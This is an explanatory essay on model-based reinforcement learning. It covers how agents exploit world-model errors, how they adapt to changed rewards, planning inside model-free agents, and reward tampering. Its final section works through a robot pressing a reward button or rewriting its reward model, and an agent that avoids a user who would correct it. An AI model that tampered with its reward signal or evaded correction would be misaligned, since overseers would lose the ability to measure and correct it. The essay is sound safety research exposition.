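**Stochastic models** let a planner average reward over possible futures instead of relying on a single prediction. If a jump earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, a deterministic model may predict 10 every time. In Lambert and colleagues' cartpole experiments, planners reached full performance with probabilistic models but never with deterministic ones. The benefit depends, however, on how the planner uses the model. PlaNet scores each plan on one random draw, so among many equally risky jumps it favors those that happened to succeed in their draw. A stochastic model may also assign high probability to wrong predictions about a room missing from its training data.

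**Ensembles** address that second kind of uncertainty. The designers train several models from different starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. Simply averaging five models with independent errors would cut the overestimate in the 1,000-plan example from 3.2 to about 1.4. A pessimistic agent goes further and maximizes the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score three routes through a maze, and the penalty is one standard deviation:

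| Route | Three predictions | Average | Average minus penalty | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unexplored corridor | 2, 7, 12 | 7 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Repainted dead end | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The penalty discourages the agent from taking the unexplored corridor, which is actually the best route. It doesn't keep the agent out of the dead end, because all three models learned to recognise exits by their colour and so make the same mistake. Pessimism helps with errors that the models don't share. Some older algorithms instead reward the agent for visiting uncertain places, which makes the agent perform worse at first but produces the data that would resolve the uncertainty.

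**Short horizons** reduce the number of predictions that can go wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives how far ahead an agent can safely look. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality will never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if

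$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. For $\varepsilon = 1$ the right side simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon is 100, so $\delta$ must be at most about 0.0001 in every state and for every action. This condition gives a worst-case guarantee, and agents often do well without meeting it. The effective horizon depends on the discount factor, not the planning horizon, so an agent that plans only three steps ahead and adds a critic still has an effective horizon of 100. Using the critic mostly replaces the model's errors with the critic's.

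**Penalties for leaving the data** make the agent maximize predicted return minus a measure of how far it departs from recorded behaviour. Lin and colleagues' change to the actor and Dreamer 4's imitation penalty are examples. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalizes individual stretches of an imagined rollout in which the video model appears to be hallucinating. As the penalty grows, the agent imitates recorded behaviour more and maximizes predicted reward less.

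*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) objects that pessimism and staying near the data both limit what an agent can discover, while collecting more data may be expensive or dangerous. It proposes repairing the world model instead, without changing the agent's objective. A person compares two imagined rollouts and says which is more physically realistic. The wording of the question matters because, if the model lets an agent pass through a maze wall, someone asked which rollout does the task better may well choose the one that does so.

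Asking for comparisons of the transitions where an ensemble disagrees most raised a model's accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 comparisons. Comparing randomly chosen rollouts raised it to 93.2%. However, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the answers, and the maze experiments measured the model's errors but didn't test whether an agent stopped exploiting them.

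### What a model-free agent can and cannot exploit

REINFORCE and PPO have no reward model, so they can't pursue a reward that exists only in a prediction. They can exploit a badly specified environment reward, and experience then reinforces the behaviour. Suppose the designer's code recognises the maze's exit by its colour, so the environment gives a reward of 1 at the repainted dead end. A REINFORCE agent that wanders in gets the reward and becomes more likely to return. PlaNet would also learn to go there, because its reward model would correctly predict the reward. When only the reward model is wrong, each visit gives a reward of 0, and training on that lowers the model's prediction for the dead end.

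*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes a badly specified reward used to train a world model itself. The model learned to generate videos of robots through reinforcement learning, with automatic quality measures as the reward. Some videos scored highly even though the robot in them failed its task. Further training on the same scores would not correct this, because the scores were the reward.

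The reward function that a model-based agent learns may be badly specified, and the agent may also learn it inaccurately.

Model-free agents that use a critic have a milder version of the second problem. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate and uses that maximum in its training targets, so it overestimates values in the same way as with the 1,000 plans, but by less. With ten equally good actions and independent errors of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high. REINFORCE uses the critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors just add noise. PPO is in between because its advantage estimates usually include the critic's predictions of later rewards.

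*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts learned models with model-free methods, where trial and error corrects mistakes. That contrast holds for an agent such as Dreamer 4, which never tests its policy in the environment during training. PlaNet, the earlier Dreamers and TD-MPC also learn by trial and error, but between trials they can optimize against the same model error many times before collecting data that contradicts it.

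## What happens when the reward changes

Neuroscientists can test whether an animal acts from habit or by considering outcomes. For example, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then let it eat pellets away from the lever until it wants no more. When they return it to the lever, a rat that considers the outcome presses less immediately, while a rat that acts from habit keeps pressing at first because it has never pressed the lever and got a pellet it didn't want. Neuroscientists call behaviour model-based if it changes like this before any relearning. A 2011 study by Daw and colleagues looked for model-based influences on human choices.

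In reinforcement learning, "model-based" describes an agent's design. An agent with a learned model can still fail the neuroscientists' test if a change in reward doesn't affect the part of the agent that chooses actions.

### If someone replaced the reward model

Suppose a maze has a red exit that gives a reward of 4 and a blue exit that gives 2, and the episode ends when the agent leaves by either. After an agent has trained there, the red exit's reward drops to 1. Someone then replaces the agent's reward model with one that predicts the new rewards correctly, and leaves all the other weights unchanged. The conclusions below are deduced from the algorithms, not from experiments.

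As in the earlier maze example, PlaNet would change course at its next decision if both exits lie within its planning horizon and the search finds them. If only the red exit is within the horizon, PlaNet still goes there for a reward of 1.

TD-MPC2 would behave more strangely, walking to the red exit and then waiting beside it without leaving. When the agent is far from both exits, every three-step plan has a predicted reward of 0, so the choice depends on the critic's estimates. The critic still assigns the red exit a value of 4, so the agent walks there. Once it is next to the exit, leaving at once scores only 1. A plan that waits, and is still next to the exit after three steps, scores $0.99^3 \times 4 \approx 3.88$, because the critic still predicts a reward of 4 on the following step. The agent therefore waits, and faces the same choice at the next step. More training on the same data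 would not help, because the recorded rewards that train the critic are out of date too. The agent would need new experience, or someone would have to correct those rewards.

Dreamer's actor would keep leaving by the red exit until training on imagined rollouts redirected it. This training requires no new steps in the maze if the recorded states where the rollouts start cover the route to the blue door. In version 3, the critic also trains on recorded rewards, which would still include the old 4s and could slow the change.

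A REINFORCE agent has no reward model to replace, so it has to go through the exit and receive the new reward before its policy can adjust. Without a baseline, a reward of 1 still makes going to the exit more likely. With a critic's estimate of about 4 as the baseline, the update uses $1 - 4 = -3$ and makes the exit less likely, but the agent still has to try the blue door to learn that it is better.

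| Agent | Parts that still reflect the old reward | What redirects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | None | Its next search, within the horizon |
| TD-MPC | Critic and actor | The next search for rewards within the horizon; new or corrected environment rewards for the rest |
| Dreamer | Critic and actor | Training on imagined rollouts |
| REINFORCE, PPO | Actor, and the critic if there is one | New episodes with the new environment reward |

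*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that first explores without any reward by planning to reach states its model predicts will be novel. Once it has a reward function, it fits a reward model to the recorded data and trains an actor in imagination. On control tasks with camera images, it did almost as well as an agent that had rewards from the start, without any further interaction for the task. This result fits the prediction for Dreamer, but the case is favourable because the new reward function covered all the recorded data and the agent had explored to visit as many kinds of state as possible.

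The planner in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) closely parallels the prediction for PlaNet. It receives a new reward function when it acts and needs no retraining. It scores each candidate plan by $\kappa J + \tilde\kappa \tilde J$, where $J$ is the original objective, $\tilde J$ is the average new reward over the plan's steps, and $\kappa$ and $\tilde\kappa$ are their weights. But it draws its candidates from a model of recorded behaviour, so they may be poor if the new task is very different from the old ones.

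### Learning about the change in one place

An agent usually has to learn the new reward from experience rather than being given a correct reward model, and it may encounter the change in only one place. In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues devised a test of this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and applied it to PlaNet and Dreamer version 2.

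The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and no reward anywhere else. Around T1 lies a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has two main phases:

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. Episodes start anywhere, and the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. T1 pays 1 and T2 still pays 2. Every episode starts inside the T1-zone, so the agent sees the new reward at T1 but nothing of the rest of the environment.

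The researchers don't tell the agent that the reward has changed. The best behaviour outside the zone is now to go to T2. To find it, the agent has to combine the new reward at T1 with what it learned earlier about T2 and the routes between them. The researchers periodically freeze the agent's learning and measure its return from starting points across the environment. The agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both phases. In a third phase, the agent again starts from points everywhere, which tests whether it can learn the new task at all when it sees the whole environment.

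MuZero failed the original version of the test in a simple environment where an underpowered car had to climb a hill. In a harder version, PlaNet and Dreamer version 2 controlled a two-part arm from camera images and received reward for every step that its tip was over a target. Both did well in the first phase and failed in the second.

The researchers had given PlaNet a larger search than usual because it sometimes got stuck in the first phase with the normal settings. For each decision, it planned 50 steps ahead in 25 rounds of 4,000 action sequences, predicting about 5 million rewards, over 40 times the usual number. Reaching a target takes about 25 actions on average, so T2 was normally within the planning horizon. A weak search is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

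### Why the agents failed

Wan and colleagues identified four failure modes, two of which they isolated in a small grid world. There the agents stored the model and the values in tables, so no neural network could be to blame. At every step, an agent used its learned model to update the value of one state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

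Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat p$ the predicted probability of each next state. Two agents that differed only in which state's value they updated learned equally well in the first phase. The agent that updated a randomly chosen state passed the test. The one that always updated its current state failed because it was never outside the T1-zone in the second phase, so it never updated the values of states there.

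Something similar probably contributes to MuZero's failure. MuZero stores the value that its search computed for each position it visits, and later trains its critic on these stored values. In the second phase, the stored values for positions outside the T1-zone still reflect the reward of 4. The agent doesn't go back to those positions, so it doesn't search from them again and replace the values.

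Another agent in the grid world had a model that predicted two steps ahead but took only the first action as input. Its predictions therefore depended on the agent's old second action, which was to keep heading for T1, so the model couldn't predict what would happen if the agent turned around. PlaNet and Dreamer don't have this problem because their models take every action as input.

Both failing model-based agents did worse than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. Sarsa(λ) kept heading for T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the failing agents mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing. For the agent that updated only its current state, a likely reason is that values had fallen inside the zone but not just outside it. The agent would then be drawn to the edge of the zone but not into it, much as TD-MPC2 would stay near the red exit.

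PlaNet and Dreamer version 2 failed because of the data in their replay buffers, the stores of past experience they train on. When the reward changed, Wan and colleagues tried both keeping the whole buffer and replacing its contents with 50 episodes of random actions.

With the old data kept, the reward models went on overestimating the reward at T1. In a later experiment of the same kind, Dreamer version 2 predicted about 2.5 there. A reward model trained with squared error predicts an average, so if a fraction $p$ of the recorded visits to T1 date from before the change, it should predict

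$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

The predicted reward at T1 is above 2, the reward at T2, whenever more than a third of the recorded visits to T1 are old. The agent would have to record more than twice as many visits at the new reward as at the old one before its reward model predicted a higher reward at T2. A prediction of 2.5 means that half of the visits are old. Dreamer version 2 stayed with T1 even in the third phase, when it could start anywhere, and much longer training didn't change that.

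With the buffer emptied, the reward models learned the new, lower reward at T1 but made completely wrong predictions elsewhere, and no longer predicted the reward of 2 at T2. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because a neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, so training it only on the T1-zone also changes its predictions for the rest of the environment.

When PlaNet fails this way, it is still maximizing predicted reward. If its reward model predicts 2.5 for T1 and 2 for T2, a search that maximizes predicted reward should choose T1. The failure is therefore consistent with the view that PlaNet's search targets predicted reward. It also shows that predicted reward can stay wrong long after the environment reward changes, even while the agent is at the place where it changed.

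### Repairing the reward model

Wan and colleagues had some success when they replaced neural networks with a linear model. In that model, each state activates only a few features, so learning about one state hardly affects the others. With it, their modified version of Dyna, a classic algorithm that updates values with a learned model, came close to the best possible return in the second phase on the car task. The version with neural networks did not, whatever buffer size they tried.

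Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, kept the neural networks and changed how the buffer discards data. An ordinary buffer, when full, drops its oldest sample regardless of which state it came from. In their buffer, once the neighbourhood of a new sample holds a set number of samples, the new sample replaces the oldest one there. New samples from T1 therefore replace old samples from T1, while the samples from T2 stay. To identify neighbouring states, the agent trains a small network on random play to give similar outputs for states one action apart and different outputs for other states.

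PlaNet and Dreamer learn from sequences, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, the method blanks out only the old reward and keeps the images and actions, so the world model can still learn from them how the arm moves.

With this buffer, PlaNet and Dreamer version 2 both passed. Dreamer's reward model predicted about 1 at T1, and the agent changed its behaviour in parts of the environment it hadn't visited since the change. This is the best evidence for the deductions about replacing the reward model. Once the predictions were right, PlaNet's search and Dreamer's training on imagined trajectories changed behaviour even in distant states. Dreamer also passed when the targets moved between episodes.

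The same experiments included a grid world with only 256 states, where a Dyna agent with a very large ordinary buffer adapted for a while and then got worse again. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to old samples dropping out of the buffer. This can't fully explain the decline, because one of the buffers was large enough to keep every sample. With that buffer, samples from outside the T1-zone must have become rare in the random batches used for training.

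*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) addresses this by using several reward heads. The agent explores at random, groups states by the reward they bring, and gives each group its own head and list of samples. Training draws equally from every list. When a classifier flags an unfamiliar reward, the agent discards that group's old samples and retrains only the group's head, with the rest of the model frozen. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with this design adapted much faster than those with local forgetting. The researchers report a similar pattern when they made the rewards noisy and when they also made the T1-zone slippery in the second phase.

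The design suits the test very well because the agents consistently settled on three groups, for T1, T2 and everywhere else, and only one group needed to change. The cheetah's reward rises smoothly with its speed, so it would not divide as neatly. Local forgetting is also limited because its measure of distance comes from random play, which may never reach large parts of a harder environment. The measure stays fixed afterwards, so it could become wrong if the environment's dynamics changed.

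### Later agents

There appear to be no published LoCA results for Dreamer version 3 or TD-MPC2. Both learn from large replay buffers, so outdated rewards would probably mislead them as well. TD-MPC2 has one advantage over MuZero, since it recomputes its critic's targets from current estimates. If the old rewards at T1 were no longer in the buffer, the lower value could spread to earlier states along recorded routes. A model-free Q-learning agent with a replay buffer might pass the LoCA test for the same reason. Alver and colleagues call the buffer a "non-parametric" model of the environment, which makes the boundary between model-based and model-free agents less clear than the test suggests.

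*Adaptive World Models* (2024) tested Dreamer agents on a different kind of change, in which a simulated robot must run at a target speed that changes between episodes or within one. The standard agent failed in some of these experiments. To find out why, the researchers gave more weight to reward prediction, in case the many observation values were outweighing the single reward. A variant that infers the current task from recent experience also failed beyond a certain point, and the researchers suspect that it needs more time when the target speed changes drastically. If the observation doesn't reveal the target speed, the same movement can earn different rewards, so a reward model based only on the movement can't predict all of them correctly.

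*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that Dreamer's parts learn from different signals, so they respond differently to change. Sampling training data uniformly from the buffer may therefore suit none of them after a sudden change. When the reward changes, as in LoCA, Dreamer must correct its reward model, and then its critic and actor must each adapt too.

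### A model-free network that follows the reward

Gwern argues that model-free agents are not always as slow to respond to a changed reward as the comparison so far suggests, because their response depends on the network and what it receives as input. Even an agent trained by REINFORCE can learn to track reward, he says, because the learning rule may produce a network that runs its own learning algorithm.

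His example is a choice between two slot machine arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. He first considers a simple feedforward network that has no input, outputs a choice, and is trained with REINFORCE. If the left arm is rewarded, the network learns to choose left. If someone then stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left forever, which fits Turner's account. If training resumes, the network has to unlearn the old choice slowly, and it has to do so again after another swap.

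Now suppose REINFORCE trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, on many such swaps, and the network receives its past rewards as input. After training, its weights are frozen and the arms swap again. The network chooses the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, then abruptly switches to the other. Since its weights are frozen, the information about the swap is in its memory.

The number of failures it tolerates makes sense as a weighing of evidence. Suppose that the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, and that before any failures the odds of a recent swap are 1 to 99. A choice that pays nothing is four times as likely if the arms have swapped. After three failures in a row the odds are $4^3/99$, or about 0.65, and after four they are $4^4/99$, or about 2.6. A network that maximizes expected reward should therefore switch after the fourth failure. (If the arms always paid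 exactly 1 and 0, one failure would be proof.)

Training reinforces this behaviour because a network that switches at the right time collects more reward over many swaps. Gwern concludes that the recurrent network has learned a model-based algorithm whose optimization target is reward, although the training algorithm was model-free. If the input also showed which arm currently gives reward, the network could learn to switch without a single failure, in the same way that the sated rat stops pressing the lever.

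The example shows that a frozen, model-free policy can track reward, but it is less clear that such a network needs a model. Gwern himself notes that a one-line rule could replace the network using a tiny fraction of the compute, by repeating the last choice if recent rewards are high enough and changing it otherwise. A network following that rule would pass the same test without predicting anything.

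The result also depends on the network receiving reward as an input. A PPO agent whose only inputs are camera images can't detect a change in its reward unless the images reveal it. In the bandit, getting reward is the whole task, so the example doesn't test whether the network would choose reward over completing a task, as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

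Other researchers have looked directly for planning inside model-free agents. They used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the MuZero experiments, with four boxes and four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network with no explicit world model, but it solves Sokoban levels better than MuZero. It solves even more levels when given extra computation steps before it moves. That could be a sign of planning, or of complicated rules of thumb that look like planning from outside.

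Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by examining the memory of a DRC agent. The memory has the same layout as the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers with only 160 weights, to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board, so the network had already computed most of this information.

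Across the whole board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and sometimes a longer route that worked replaced a short one that would not. When the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, the routes predicted its later actions steadily better.

A probe could pick up information that the agent never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They changed its memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from random probes:

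| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore influence what the agent does. They also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

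*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar agent on difficult standard levels. A probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success in any of the three alternative directions counted. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, far less often than in the handmade levels. The box plan seems to determine what the agent does, which is reasonable because the agent's own steps mostly follow from where the boxes have to go.

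The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. It apparently does this to gain time for computation. Its plans improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 on other steps at the same stage of a level. When the researchers gave the agent six free steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Solving a level adds 10 to the reward, so a four-step circle, which subtracts 0.4, is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 4 percentage points.

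It is less certain whether the agent searches as PlaNet does. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network represents a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't correlate with how much work a standard search algorithm needs for the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan by learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues interpret the way the agent abandons routes that don't work as evaluation, though their evidence consists of examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives evidence that the network represents the plan fairly directly, with many channels each representing a tendency to move in one particular direction, either soon or later on.

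Neither Sokoban study changed the reward, so neither shows whether the plans would change with it. The network receives the board as input, but not its rewards. If someone froze its weights and began rewarding it for keeping boxes off the targets, it would presumably still plan 50 steps ahead to push them on. That is model-based behaviour in a sense, but it fails the rat's test. Gwern's recurrent network passes a version of that test, though it may not plan at all. A network that planned like DRC and also received its past rewards as input might both plan and pass the test, and neither REINFORCE nor PPO rules this out.

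## Whether such an agent would tamper with its reward

Researchers changed the rewards in the experiments with changed rewards, but an agent that can reach the machinery behind its reward might also change the reward itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. They distinguish it from gaming a reward function, where the agent collects unintended reward but leaves the reward process alone. A robot that goes to the repainted dead end because the designer's code wrongly classifies it as the exit is gaming the reward function, while a robot that edits the code is tampering with it. An older word for tampering is "wireheading", which recalls experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language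 Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, in which the agent interferes with the measurement of reward.

### A robot and a button

Imagine a robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends sorting parcels, in a room with a button on the wall. While the robot holds the button down, the reward signal reads 10. The robot can't sort while it walks or presses, and walking earns 0. (The conclusions about this robot follow from the algorithms and not from an experiment.)

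Until something presses the button, the recorded rewards fit two explanations equally well. Reward may depend on the parcels, or it may depend on the signal that reaches the robot's computer. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based a 2022 paper on this ambiguity, which The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarizes. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is, and an agent receives that number as its reward through a camera. Past rewards matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It gets the number on the paper as its reward, and from then on it maximizes what the camera sees.

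In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that programmers can give a chess program an exact model of its environment, but nobody can write one for the real world, so an agent acting there has to learn how its actions lead to reward. PlaNet, Dreamer and TD-MPC also learn this, but they would not deliberately run the paper experiment. PlaNet has a single reward model rather than a set of rival explanations with probabilities, and its planner does not score plans higher for gaining information.

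If the agent has never pressed the button, its reward model can only extrapolate the reward for pressing it. Every recorded step away from the parcels had a reward of 0, so the model probably predicts about 0 at the button too, and the agent keeps sorting. The first press would have to come from exploration noise or a wrong prediction. A novelty-seeking agent like Plan2Explore would be more likely to press the button.

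### After one press

Now the robot bumps into the button once, and the reward model learns to predict 10 for holding it down. PlaNet's planner looks 12 steps ahead. If the button is $k$ steps away, walking there and holding it for the remaining steps scores $10(12-k)$:

| Steps to the button | Keep sorting | Walk and press |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 100 |
| 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 11 | 12 | 10 |
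| 12 or more | 12 | 0 |

PlaNet therefore heads for the button from up to ten steps away, as long as its search finds the route. A critic extends that range. With $\gamma = 0.99$, sorting forever has a discounted return of 100 and pressing forever has one of 1,000. Once TD-MPC2's critic has learned these values, walking to the button has a higher estimated return than sorting from up to 229 steps away.

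One press changes a REINFORCE policy much less. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the parcels are beside the button and a policy with one weight chooses between sorting and pressing, with a 1% probability of pressing. If the baseline is 1, the press has an advantage of 9. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by $0.1 \times 9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$, and the probability of pressing rises to about 2.4%.

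Further presses have a similar effect. If the baseline stays at 1, sorting has an advantage of 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. The robot becomes more likely to press than to sort after its sixth press, which comes on average about 75 decisions after the first. A policy-gradient agent can also learn to tamper, but it needs repeated presses, so a supervisor has more time to notice.

Dreamer's actor also learns gradually, but it can train on imagined rollouts. Suppose 100 of an update's 2,500 starting points are beside the button, and the actor presses it on 1% of steps. The 15-step rollouts from those 100 points would contain about 15 imagined presses, so the actor can learn to press the button without touching the real one again.

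Turner argued that an agent that never tries a drug receives no update towards it. The same reasoning applies to a planner that has never pressed its reward button, provided that its reward model doesn't wrongly predict reward there. There is little protection after the first press, because the reward model can learn from a single accidental press that the button gives reward, and the planner can then plan to press it again.

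To prevent accidental presses early in training, Turner suggests keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing does. He expects that by then the agent will have other goals and will avoid a press that might replace them. This advice could backfire for PlaNet. Once its model predicts the effect of the button, the planner will press it, because the planner's score has no term for preserving a goal.

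Further experience does not correct the behaviour either, although it does at the repainted dead end. When PlaNet presses the button, the signal really is 10, so the new data confirms the prediction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

### Why one press may fail to register

The reward model may hardly change after a single press. If the replay buffer holds a million steps and each update samples 2,500 of them, the press appears in only about one update in 400. The model could also fail to predict the reward from a press that lasts one step, just as Dreamer's reward model failed to predict sparse rewards in the *DreamSmooth* experiments.

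The button may also be too small in the camera image for the latent state to encode whether the robot is pressing it. Suppose the robot's gripper was near the button on ten recorded steps, all with the same latent state, and pressed it on one of them. The reward was 10 on that step and 0 on the other nine, so a model trained with squared error predicts the mean, 1. Going to the button then scores no more than sorting. If the gripper was near the button on only four steps, still with one press, the prediction is 2.5 and PlaNet goes to the button from up to seven steps away.

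### A press in recorded data

If an agent learns from recordings that include another robot pressing the button, the data is already enough to distinguish the two explanations, so the agent doesn't need to press the button by accident itself.

What the agent learns from the recorded press depends on how the designers obtain the rewards. If they stored the signal as it arrived, the press has a reward of 10, and the reward model learns to predict it. If they compute the rewards afterwards by counting sorted parcels, much as Hafner and colleagues computed rewards from game logs for Dreamer 4, the press gets a reward of 0. This helps only if the recorded robot couldn't also tamper with the parcel count.

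If the data does contain the tampered reward, an agent like Dreamer 4 could learn to press in imagination. Its sign-based update would limit the influence of the 10, but an ordinary expected-return objective would not. For a single choice, maximizing expected advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a prior gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, an advantage of 0.1 over sorting multiplies the odds of pressing by about 1.4, and an advantage of 9 multiplies them by about ten trillion. With an advantage of 9, the penalty for departing from recorded behaviour would be almost useless.

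Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training but leave the details for later work. With offline training, pressing afterwards can't raise any reward the agent was trained on. But an agent that learned from the recordings to press may still do so, even if it no longer receives a reward signal.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers an agent that knows it will see no more rewards. It can't run the paper experiment, so it keeps both explanations and maximizes a weighted average of them. In the magic-box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and also try to improve the world.

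Suppose our robot knows what the button does to the signal and assigns probability $q$ to the explanation that the signal determines its reward. Sorting earns 1 per step under either explanation, and pressing earns $10q$ on average, so the robot presses if $q$ is above 10%. Cohen assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps very large rewards under one explanation from outweighing the other. If the designers capped the signal at 1, pressing would never score higher than sorting.

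### Changing the signal and changing the reward model

The button changes the environment reward. A robot with access to its own computer could instead rewrite its reward model to output 100 for every latent state. Suppose the button and the computer are both six steps away. PlaNet's present reward model would score the plans as follows:

| Plan | Signal once it arrives | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
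| Sort for 12 steps | 1 per step | 12 |
| Walk six steps, hold the button for six | 10 per step | 60 |
| Walk six steps, rewrite the reward model | 0 per step | 0 |

The rewritten model would score any plan at 1,200, but the planner chooses using the current weights, which predict no reward for standing at a computer.

Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimization. They say Schmidhuber may have proposed the first version in 2007, and they list Dewey (2011) among others who discussed it. An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future states, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's parameters at time $t$. An agent with this design, choosing at time $k$, instead maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, so a later change to the parameters doesn't affect the score.

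They illustrate the difference with a small grid world where the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks. Visiting a user corrects the reward function. Stepping on certain tiles switches the payment for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. Three agents behave differently:

- An ordinary agent makes both payments positive, then collects rocks and diamonds.
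- An agent that uses its current reward function, and foresees that a new one would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function but plans as if it would keep following that function neither avoids the user nor seeks the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

PlaNet uses its reward model the way the last agent uses its reward function. It scores all 12 steps of a plan with the model's current weights. Its planning doesn't account for the possibility that it will act on different weights later, so it has no incentive to resist retraining. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of work by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, reports a related result: some standard agents ignore the possibility that someone will override their actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that methods like Q-learning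 may naturally behave like the last agent.

However, the reward function in their analysis is the code that computes the agent's reward, while PlaNet's reward model predicts what that code will output. Planning with the current reward model keeps the agent from rewriting the model, but not from tampering with the reward signal, because the planner still gives the button a score of 60. To protect against the button, the designers would have to let the planner apply today's reward code to imagined states. That code would count no sorted parcels and give the button 0.

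### How far the protection goes

A planner can evaluate a plan to rewrite its reward model only if its world model can represent the change. PlaNet's latent state summarizes camera images and actions, neither of which includes the agent's weights. Cohen calls this kind of tampering a "phantom" problem for model-based agents. An agent with a known reward function doesn't need to model that function, so its world model doesn't include how its actions could change it. PlaNet's reward model is learned, but the agent doesn't predict changes to it either.

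A more capable agent might model its own software. Judged by its current reward model, it might still gain nothing from rewriting that model as an end in itself, but it could have other reasons to do so. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if people inspect a robot's reward model and trust the robot more when they like what they find. The robot might then rewrite the model to win their cooperation.

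Ordinary training would tend to undo a rewrite of the reward model, because the recorded rewards of 0 and 1 would pull its predictions back down from 100. But if the robot tampers with the reward signal by pressing the button, retraining fits the reward model to the recorded reward of 10, and planning with the updated model then favours pressing it again.

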